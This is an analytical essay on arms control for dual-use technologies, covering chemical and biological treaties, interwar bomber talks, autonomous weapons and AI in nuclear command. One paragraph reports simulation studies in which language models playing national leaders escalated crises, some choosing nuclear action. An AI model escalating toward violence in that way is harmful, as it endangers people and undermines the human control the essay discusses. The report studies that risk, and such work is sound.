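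Limits on space technology, by contrast, became harder to verify. In 1966 American analysts thought that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for inspection of satellites. During the 1970s spacecraft became better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces also came to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and by the 1980s shipping companies and surveyors used them too.

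American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. The Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which the United States was still building. The Americans considered the Shuttle a civilian craft and refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that it would never be used to attack a satellite. Some Soviet officials feared that the Shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Attempts in 1981–82 and 1987–89 also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help but could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about American space systems.

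Vaynman and Volpe make a good case that technology mattered here. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second SALT agreement on missiles while their talks on satellites were getting nowhere. Poor relations cannot easily explain that difference, since the Soviet Union did not invade Afghanistan until December. The later failures are less clear-cut. In 1983 President Reagan announced a missile defence programme, to be based partly in space, which a ban on anti-satellite weapons might have restricted. His officials therefore had another reason to call a ban unverifiable.

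Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses. An American official wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear plants from outside, but usually could not tell what happened in them without inspection. West German officials worried that year that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they did not complain that inspectors would learn anything about West Germany's other forces. President Johnson tried to calm such worries by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors. Inspection also benefited West Germany, because the Soviet Union had less reason to attack if it could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

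Negotiators can ease the trade-off by choosing which part of a weapons programme to inspect. Coe and Vaynman point out that states make fissile material in a few large plants but could turn it into bombs at any of many military bases. Inspectors who monitor production therefore see fewer unrelated secrets. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that inspection data could still help an enemy choose targets within a nuclear programme. A government with reason to expect air strikes on its enrichment plants, as Iran's now has, may consider that a serious risk.

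States could verify limits on battleships without inspectors, unlike limits on nuclear plants. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of the great powers' large warships. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and no merchant ship carried such heavy guns or armour. The British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". It accepted that a navy might slightly exceed the tonnage limits unnoticed, but did not think this would matter much. The treaties held back competition in battleships until the mid-1930s, although navies responded by building many cruisers up to the permitted size. Germany and Japan later abandoned the limits after political changes at home.

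The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers, so each government would have needed inspectors to watch the others. Britain objected to inspection because its own stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if France saw the shortage, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the powers could have made verification easier by banning all mechanised vehicles, so that nobody had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but that this would have meant giving up the vehicles' value to the economy.

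### How much depends on the coding?

Vaynman and Volpe judged that none of the 29 episodes counts against the theory, which is a suspiciously good result. They scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended. Under their codebook, coders also note whether people at the time worried about distinguishing military from civilian use. Negotiators who rejected a treaty often cited this worry, so the same statement can count as evidence of both the cause and the effect.

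Vaynman and Volpe's placement of chemical technology is hard to defend. They give it the same scores as modern biotechnology, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they put chemical technology in the cell for technologies with few uses, where they expect intrusive inspections, and biotechnology in the dead zone. Both cases appear to fit because the chemical weapons treaty has inspections and the biological one does not. They justify the chemical placement by saying that chemical weapons had only a niche role in armed forces, but they say the same of biological weapons. Elsewhere in their data, one high score is enough to place a technology among those with many uses. By that rule, chemical technology would belong in the dead zone, and the inspections in its treaty would be a clear counterexample.

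Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone because no treaty limits them, but they report no attempt to negotiate one. They treat early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, which also lack agreements, as neutral because states had other reasons not to want limits. If motor vehicles were neutral too, the dead zone would contain only three clear failures, over drones, cyber weapons and space.

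More accurate coding would sometimes strengthen the case for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe rate fixed-wing aircraft as easy to distinguish from 1903 to 2020. But Coe and Vaynman quote British officials in 1921 on "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation", and report that the United States ruled out limits on military aircraft for the same reason. If interwar aircraft were coded as a separate episode, they would probably fall in the dead zone, and the failure to limit them would fit the theory.

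A simple count of agreements supports a narrower conclusion. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where military use was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard. In the easy cases, integration made no difference to whether states agreed. The theory gives widely used weapons only "modest" prospects, yet all 16 of their episodes produced an agreement. But the bar for counting as an agreement is low. In three of the 16, the victors in a war imposed limits on the losers, and some of the warship agreements are voluntary and unmonitored. Integration may still affect the form an agreement takes, which is much of what Vaynman and Volpe set out to explain.

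The cell with the best prospects contains only two episodes, missiles after 1970 and space technology before 1970. Both involve the same two superpowers and ways of delivering nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about other countries or technologies. Vaynman has also co-written rival explanations of the missile case. She and Coe attributed the success of the SALT talks to better surveillance satellites, while she and Volpe argued that the rockets had become easier to tell apart. Both changes probably mattered, because distinctive silos help a government verify limits only if it can see them.

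### What politics explains

Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in the early 1980s and succeeded in 1987, although the weapons had hardly changed. The first American proposal would have allowed inspectors to go anywhere at any time, and both governments came to see this as too dangerous. Negotiators later designed a narrower scheme that gave inspectors access to only one production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had also concluded that their armed forces opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence and bureaucratic excess. The narrower scheme reduced the risk of revealing secrets, but the treaty also depended on Soviet leaders being willing to overrule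 their generals.

Governments also decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements rather than figures that experts had derived from the seismic evidence. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

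Some governments want more from arms control than mutual restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. It argues that the American negotiators of the 1972 treaty on missile defences pursued a mixture of them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. The naval treaties are evidence against the strongest version of this view, because rivals did limit their most prestigious ships for more than a decade. The institute also complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve agreements. This complaint is harder to dismiss, because detection does not deter violations if the other side is unwilling to respond.

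A state with enough power over another can impose verification even when the technology makes it difficult. After the First World War, the victors inspected German factories, many of which could make both weapons and civilian goods. One company, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under cover of railway work, but British and French officials still thought the inspection system worked. Germany had to accept the disclosure that inspections involved because it had lost the war.

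An agreement can lapse even when the technology favours arms control, as New START did. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists earlier losses, including the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and on conventional forces in Europe. Domestic politics may also help start agreements. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a new book in which Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

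Vaynman and Volpe suggest that politics may matter most where technology poses few obstacles. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because one can blame the failure of a missile treaty on politics and that of a satellite treaty on technology. Comparing talks between the same governments at the same time, such as the missile and satellite talks of 1979, is more informative because the politics were similar.

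### Predictions about AI, and rules about behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe count only arms, so their data do not cover AI or the microprocessors it runs on. In an online appendix, they scored twelve examples of the technologies they had excluded and rated ten, including semiconductors, railways and high-performance computers, as hard to distinguish and widely used. They do not count the absence of treaties limiting such technologies as evidence for the dead zone, because states had little to gain from limiting them.

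They nevertheless predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They think military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the software. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell what it was for. Governments would refuse, because their armed forces and industries would use the same techniques in many systems, and a rival could learn about all of those systems by studying one.

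This reasoning is strongest for finished software, which a state can copy and adapt without any outward sign. It is weaker as a prediction about every stage of making an AI system. Military uses of nuclear technology were also hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but negotiators found one part of the technology that inspectors could watch. Daley observes that developers train advanced AI models in large buildings full of chips that use a great deal of power, although the same building may also serve businesses and intelligence agencies. Vaynman and Volpe also deliberately did not test their theory on this kind of technology. Their prediction about AI may be right, but the 29 episodes support it only indirectly.

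Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing a technology in the dead zone should regulate behaviour instead of possession. Governments could then look for the effects of a forbidden act without searching factories or reading software. For example, in April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles fired from the ground, and other governments later made the same promise. States can check this without inspecting spacecraft, because radar can track the debris from a shattered satellite. But the promise leaves the missiles in place, so a state could keep it for years and still destroy satellites on the first day of a war.

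Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that, under this approach, other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. They think this may be tolerable, given how hard the alternatives are to verify. Whether it is tolerable depends on the harm and on whether the victim can identify who caused it. A government that loses one satellite can still retaliate, and tracking data may show who fired the missile. A cyber attack on a power grid is obvious within minutes, but investigators may need months to establish who was behind it. Punishing whoever released a contagious disease will not stop the epidemic.

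## What can a treaty forbid when the technology is also useful?

A treaty can limit a useful technology in five main ways. It can ban an object, cap how many each side may own, require owners to report listed items, ban anything held for a hostile purpose, or ban a particular use in war. Many treaties combine several of these methods, and each method depends on the technology having certain features.

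| Rule | Example | What the technology must be like | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the object | Anti-personnel landmines | The weapon differs clearly from anything civilians need | Civilian items that can do the same job stay legal |
| Cap the number | Battleships, missile launchers | Units are large, slow to build and easy to count | Fails for anything people can copy or make cheaply |
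| List controlled items | Schedules of chemicals | Experts can name the dangerous items in advance | Somebody may invent an item that is not on the list |
| Ban by purpose | Chemical and biological weapons | Quantity, packaging or secrecy gives the purpose away | The same item can be legal or illegal |
| Ban a use | Blinding lasers | Others can recognise the forbidden act | The weapon may remain available |

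Narrow definitions go out of date quickly. In 1899, European governments agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. German troops at Ypres in 1915 released chlorine from canisters instead, which was technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. The modern chemical and biological treaties closed this kind of loophole by basing their bans on what an agent is intended for.

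### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers it. Article II defines chemical weapons to include "Toxic chemicals and their precursors" (the ingredients used to make them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, which is unrelated to the economists' term "general-purpose technologies".

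The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion makes every toxic chemical a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't depend on their toxicity, such as burning them as rocket fuel. Because the criterion names no chemicals, it covers common ones as well as those nobody had considered when the treaty took effect in 1997. Chlorine is used to disinfect drinking water and is on none of the treaty's lists, but a barrel of it dropped on a town is a chemical weapon.

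The same substance can therefore be legal or illegal depending on who uses it. Police may use tear gas on rioters, because law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but soldiers may not use it on enemy troops. CNAS calls this result perverse. But one practical argument for it is that a soldier who sees a cloud of gas cannot tell whether it is tear gas or nerve gas, and may respond with something worse.

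Inspectors cannot visit every business that owns something poisonous, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine who must report and whom inspectors may visit. The lists do not limit the ban itself. Britain's national authority for the treaty, UKNA, explains the rules to firms in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

| Category | Example | Sites open to routine inspection | Minimum notice | Longest inspection |
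|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | Any declared production site | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that is one step from mustard gas | Sites handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
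| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Most sites making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The last row is there because a plant that makes harmless organic chemicals may be able to switch to dangerous ones.

Companies send their figures to the national authority, which declares them to the OPCW. A team of two to four inspectors then usually visits a selection of sites. They tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration, look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and check that nobody is diverting material. Sometimes they take samples. In British experience, inspectors typically visit a Schedule 2 site every three or four years, whereas a plutonium plant has resident inspectors.

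Phosgene shows why the regime has to be light. It caused most of the deaths from chemical weapons in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics and pesticides. According to *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3*, from India's national authority (NACWC), a site must declare its output above 30 tonnes a year and becomes open to inspection above 200 tonnes. A hypothetical plant might make 50,000 tonnes a year and turn all of it into MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam. By the chemical equation, each tonne of MDI takes about 0.79 tonnes of phosgene, so the plant should produce about 63,000 tonnes of MDI. If its books are accurate to 1 per cent, 500 tonnes of phosgene could go missing unnoticed. In December 1915, German troops attacked near Ypres with less than a fifth of that amount of gas, a mixture of phosgene and chlorine, and caused about a thousand British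 casualties.

Accounting therefore cannot protect against diversion of phosgene the way it can, imperfectly, for plutonium. Storage and equipment are better evidence of a plant's purpose. Most manufacturers pipe phosgene straight into the next reaction because it is dangerous to store, so a large stock would need explaining. Equipment for filling shells would be even harder to explain. Phosgene is also a poor weapon against troops with modern gas masks, which makes the remaining uncertainty easier to accept.

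The treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. Inspectors need to give only 12 hours' notice and can work around the clock for up to 84 hours. No member has ever requested one, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's first years. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, it has helped to clear its rival. The option may still deter some cheating, but it deters less each time a member accuses another without requesting an inspection.

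The treaty's greatest success is the destruction of old stockpiles. On 7 July 2023, workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the American stockpile, which was also the last in any member's declared stocks (OPCW, 2023). Members had declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors could watch the destruction closely because munitions filled with nerve gas have no civilian use to protect.

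Syria shows that destroying what a country declares may not eliminate its chemical weapons. It joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by 2014, but President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017, the organisation's first formal finding that a member had used chemical weapons (Arms Control Law, *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government has helped inspectors look for what remains. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities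 for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Koblentz warns that the United States has meanwhile halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

Russia has also broken the ban, according to several Western governments. Britain blamed Russian agents for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not yet on any of the schedules. The attack was illegal anyway under the general purpose criterion, and members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year. The United States has accused Russian forces of using riot-control gas and the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. These are serious violations, but no army since the 1980s has used gas on the scale that Iraq did against Iran.

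### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines its ban by purpose, but it has no inspectors. Members may not develop, produce or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic purposes, such as vaccination, are those that prevent disease. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

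Vaynman and Volpe would attribute the lack of inspectors to the technology. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, offers a different reason: governments cared more about monitoring chemical weapons because they thought them more effective on the battlefield. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and in 1972 the Soviet Union was also refusing all on-site inspections. The technology alone therefore does not account for the gap, and was probably not the main cause at the time.

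The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal custody of the treaty, and it then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that also developed some medicines and vaccines, which gave it a civilian cover. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them for years.

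A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols. Their hosts said the equipment was for defensive research. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty. Follow-up visits soon stalled, and Russia has never opened its main military laboratories.

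A factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, shows the limits of judging purpose by quantity. Its designers intended it to produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime mobilisation, far more than any vaccine maker needs, so the product would have been plainly illegal. But most of that agent did not exist in peacetime. Inspectors would have found empty fermenters, and only the plans for wartime production, the bomb-filling lines and the equipment for drying and milling spores would have revealed the factory's purpose.

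Trager argues that the treaty still reduced the danger, because few governments will admit to having biological weapons and scientists cannot openly make a career of them. He acknowledges that nobody can know what states would have built without it. The Soviet case counts against his argument, since tens of thousands of people worked in the programme while the treaty was in force. But they worked in secret, without customers or open exchange with foreign colleagues, which probably slowed them down.

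Members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 the draft was about 200 pages long. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories, and to accept some visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat (the detection problem) but would expose American biodefence work and company secrets (the disclosure problem). In December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference ended without a result.

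The American objection was partly self-interested. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ-making plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and that the CIA had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials considered both projects defensive, and they may well have been right. But under a ban by purpose, the legality of such work depends on motives that outsiders cannot observe, and the protocol would have required more openness about it.

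In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including its provisions on compliance and verification, and told it to finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on a package that would have created one body to advise members on scientific developments and another to help poorer countries with biotechnology, but it needed consensus and did not reach it. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. As of late 2026 the treaty still has no inspectors, and its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

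### Bombers and airliners

Between the world wars, governments tried to distinguish military aircraft from civilian ones by their performance. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having military aircraft, so in 1922 the Allies set limits above which a German aircraft would count as military. A civilian aircraft could fly no faster than 170 kilometres an hour, climb no higher than 4,000 metres and carry no more than 600 kilograms. The better airliners that German firms wanted to build would also have exceeded these limits. Some manufacturers moved work abroad, and the Allies dropped most of the limits in 1926.

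The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, considered abolishing bombers everywhere, but delegates soon ran into the problem that airliners could be converted into bombers. A large airliner already had the range and lifting capacity to bomb a city, and mechanics could add bomb racks. If every country scrapped its bombers, the one with the most airliners would have the strongest bombing force. The French worried most about Germany, which had no legal air force but had one of Europe's largest airlines, Lufthansa.

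France therefore proposed to put civil aviation under international control as well. Its plan of November 1932 would have abolished bombers, placed European air transport under an international organisation and given the League of Nations an air force to punish aggressors. Winston Churchill had earlier supported a similar idea. Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) traces such plans to internationalists who thought aviation was naturally peaceful and could bring nations together if governments stopped misusing it. Trager counts these plans among the few broad campaigns to limit the spread of a technology because people considered it dangerous in itself.

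Each major power had a reason to refuse. Germany would not give up control of its airline while its neighbours kept their air forces. The United States was outside the League and had a large domestic air network that posed no threat to Europe. Britain wanted to keep its imperial air routes under British control. Its draft convention of March 1933 would have banned bombing except "for police purposes in certain outlying regions", meaning colonial territories such as Aden, where the Royal Air Force bombed rebellious tribes. Governments also disagreed about who would command a League air force, and smaller states feared that the great powers would control it.

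Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". This belief made abolition seem urgent but also made governments afraid to disarm first. Germany left the disarmament conference in October 1933, and the main negotiations petered out the next year. The fear that airliners would be converted into bombers was reasonable, because the German air force used a military version of the Junkers Ju 52 airliner as one of its first bombers and flew it in the Spanish Civil War. By the end of the 1930s specialised bombers had outclassed converted airliners, so a ban might have been easier to monitor, but the political opportunity had passed.

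CNAS draws a more optimistic lesson from this period. It argues that states failed to control aircraft and submarines because of how armed forces used them in battle, and that limits on civilian use were unnecessary. It also suggests that a complete ban on military aircraft might have worked better than rules about bombing. But civilian use matters much more to a ban on possessing a weapon than to a ban on using it. The wartime rules failed for the reasons CNAS gives. When delegates in Geneva considered abolishing bombers, however, one of their main obstacles was that civilian aircraft could be converted into bombers.

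Similar plans returned at the Chicago aviation conference of 1944, where Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international authority own and run the main air routes. Most delegates preferred national airlines with common technical rules, and that choice led to ICAO, today's civil aviation agency. ICAO's rules made flying safer but did not limit bombers. Zaidi shows that many ideas about aviation also reappeared in the proposals for international control of atomic energy after 1945.

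### When a ban on use works

A ban on use lets governments keep the technology and its civilian industry, so negotiators do not have to distinguish airliners from bombers. Lamberth and Scharre, who also wrote the CNAS study, reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient rules against poison to modern treaties to find out what made some succeed. They group the conditions for success under desirability and feasibility.

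Desirability is a balance between a weapon's military value and what they call its horribleness, meaning the suffering, indiscriminate harm or instability that it causes. Military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states that have them find them too useful to give up. Feasibility depends on four things:

- **Clarity.** Every party must know what the rule allows. "No gas" is easier to follow than a rule allowing gas in some places.
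- **Ability to comply.** Armed forces must be able to keep the rule in battle, even when somebody makes a mistake.
- **Ability to verify.** Each state must have some way to see whether others are keeping the rule, with or without inspectors.
- **Number of states.** The fewer governments that have to agree, the better the prospects.

Most wartime restraint depends on fear of retaliation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities until August 1940, when German crews went off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. Submarine rules broke down for a different reason. They required a submarine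 to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed the submarine to attack by any merchant crew with a gun.

The conditions are sensible but imprecise. Lamberth and Scharre do not say how much military value outweighs how much horror, so the labels are easy to assign once the outcome is known. They also note that complicated treaties can succeed when they involve few states and apply in peacetime, as the American and Soviet missile limits did. The conditions are more useful for identifying likely problems than for predicting which treaties will last.

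The ban on blinding lasers meets most of these conditions. In 1995 several countries were developing lasers that could burn the retina from a distance, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That October, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful weapons, agreed to ban the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, as well as their sale or transfer to anyone. The rule sets no limit on a laser's power, because a powerful laser can also measure distance or cut steel. As with chemicals, whether a laser is banned depends on what its maker designed it to do.

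No army has used lasers to blind troops on a large scale since then. Armies gave up little by complying, because the protocol still permits dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily, and lasers that guide bombs or disable sensors. CNAS cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that this narrow scope helped the ban succeed. CNAS also warns that the ban may not hold in a major war, because soldiers who often blinded people by accident might begin to do it deliberately.

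### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The American Phalanx gun, which has protected ships from incoming missiles since 1980, can fire automatically because a human would be too slow. A treaty banning autonomous weapons would therefore have to make exceptions or require navies to give up a defence they rely on.

The military value of autonomy is high and probably rising. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones that can follow a target after jamming cuts the link to the operator. Trager fears that governments could use swarms to target political opponents, and that victims might not know who had attacked them, but he notes an argument that such weapons could reduce accidental civilian deaths. The balance between value and horror therefore favours a ban much less than it did for blinding lasers.

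A treaty limiting military AI would be hard to agree on and enforce. A rule of "no AI" would be too vague, since armies use AI to maintain trucks and sort photographs as well as to choose targets. Many countries can make or buy drones, so many would have to agree. An autonomous system may also behave in ways its designers did not predict, which makes accidental violations likely. Even if inspectors could examine a weapon's software, the owner could install a different version after they left.

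Lamberth and Scharre suggest ways around this last problem. Inspectors could fit devices that report any change of software, though an innocent update just before a crisis might then look like cheating. Manufacturers could build the permitted program into a chip that nobody can rewrite. States could also ban something visible, such as all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. That rule would be far easier to verify, and so more feasible, but less desirable because armies would lose one of their most useful weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, make a more basic objection. Nuclear inspectors can measure neutrons, but researchers have no comparable measurement, one that all experts would accept, of what an AI system will do.

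Rules about visible behaviour look more practical. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on how crewless ships should act near other vessels, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Other crews could see a ship break such a rule, whatever software it was running. The rule would mainly help prevent accidental clashes in peacetime and would not limit what the ships did in a war.

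Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. After eight years they had found almost no common ground, Trager reports, and in December 2021 they barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks. The talks have since produced draft text on what an agreement might contain, but the group decides by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026. More than 150 states backed further work in a UN vote in late 2025, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The expert group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026, and no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. National rules may come sooner in the United States, where a Senate panel had approved some on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to Arms Control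 Today (2026).

### Human control of nuclear launch

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch meets more of the conditions. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the harm from an error would be enormous. The rule is simple to state, and a government is unlikely to break it by accident. Governments also give up little by making the promise, because a state whose submarines can survive an attack does not need to let a machine fire back within seconds.

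Experiments with language models give some further reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Text simulations are a poor guide to how a real command system would behave, but governments have no reason to want to test this with real weapons.

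Verification is the weak point, as Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge, because nobody outside a country can observe the role of AI in its nuclear command system. This may matter less than it does for other weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states need less monitoring when they have little to gain from cheating, and most nuclear states would gain little from secretly handing the launch decision to a machine. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker, so even then people took the final step.

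States have made statements about AI in nuclear command, but as of late 2026 they have no binding agreement. The United States committed itself to human control of nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, over the opposition of the United States and Russia.

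The existing promises also do not cover most of the command system. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for a new military command network, in which AI helps to analyse incoming information, includes connecting the network to nuclear command and communications. A president could then keep sole authority to launch while relying on software to identify which radar signals looked like an attack and to select which options to present. With only minutes to decide, the president might have little choice but to trust the software.

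## Why do general-purpose technologies spread more easily than weapons?

Arms control gets harder as more states and groups acquire the technology it covers. A weapon usually proliferates because a government decides it wants one and then builds it, buys it or gets help from an ally, often in secret and against the wishes of other states. A general-purpose technology can spread without such a decision. For example, a country that puts computers in its offices also gains machines and programmers it could use to attack another country's networks.

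Some single-purpose weapons spread easily too. Dozens of armies and rebel groups have laid landmines, because a simple one costs only a few dollars to make. Nuclear weapons have spread much less, partly because they require fissile material, which is an excludable input, meaning that those who have it can keep it from others. How easily a technology spreads therefore depends on its cost and its need for excludable inputs, as well as its purpose. Civilian demand for general-purpose technologies tends to lower their cost and attract more suppliers, which makes any one input harder to withhold.

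### How civilian demand spreads a technology

Customers pay for general-purpose technologies and for each improvement to them, whereas taxpayers pay for warheads. Phone makers bought so many cameras, motion sensors and lightweight batteries that prices fell sharply, and drone makers then used the same parts. Similarly, people who play video games paid for the development of graphics chips, which turned out to suit neural networks. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition system that revived interest in neural networks.

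Knowledge and software spread even more easily because copying them costs almost nothing. AI Frontiers points out that AI companies also make money by getting their models to as many users as they can. Some release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, copy and change. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. These closed models still reach millions of people, but the company can monitor users or cut them off.

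A buyer refused by one supplier can usually find another. For example, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on a widely used index of AI ability, and open models held the next four. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60 per cent as much. Mozilla makes open-source software and favours open AI, but the ranking comes from an independent testing firm, Artificial Analysis.

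Competition and better engineering also make any fixed level of performance cheaper over time. OpenAI released GPT-4o, then one of the best models in the world, in May 2024. By December, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the weights of a model that scored 94.1 on a combination of four tests run by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared with GPT-4o's 95.5. Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress.

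### What slows adoption

Acquiring a technology is easier than using it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explained the spread of military innovations by how much they cost and how much organisations must change to use them. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require extensive reorganisation. Britain completed the first one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and a century later only a handful of navies could operate large carriers. Suicide bombing costs very little, but some older militant groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less reorganisation than carriers do.

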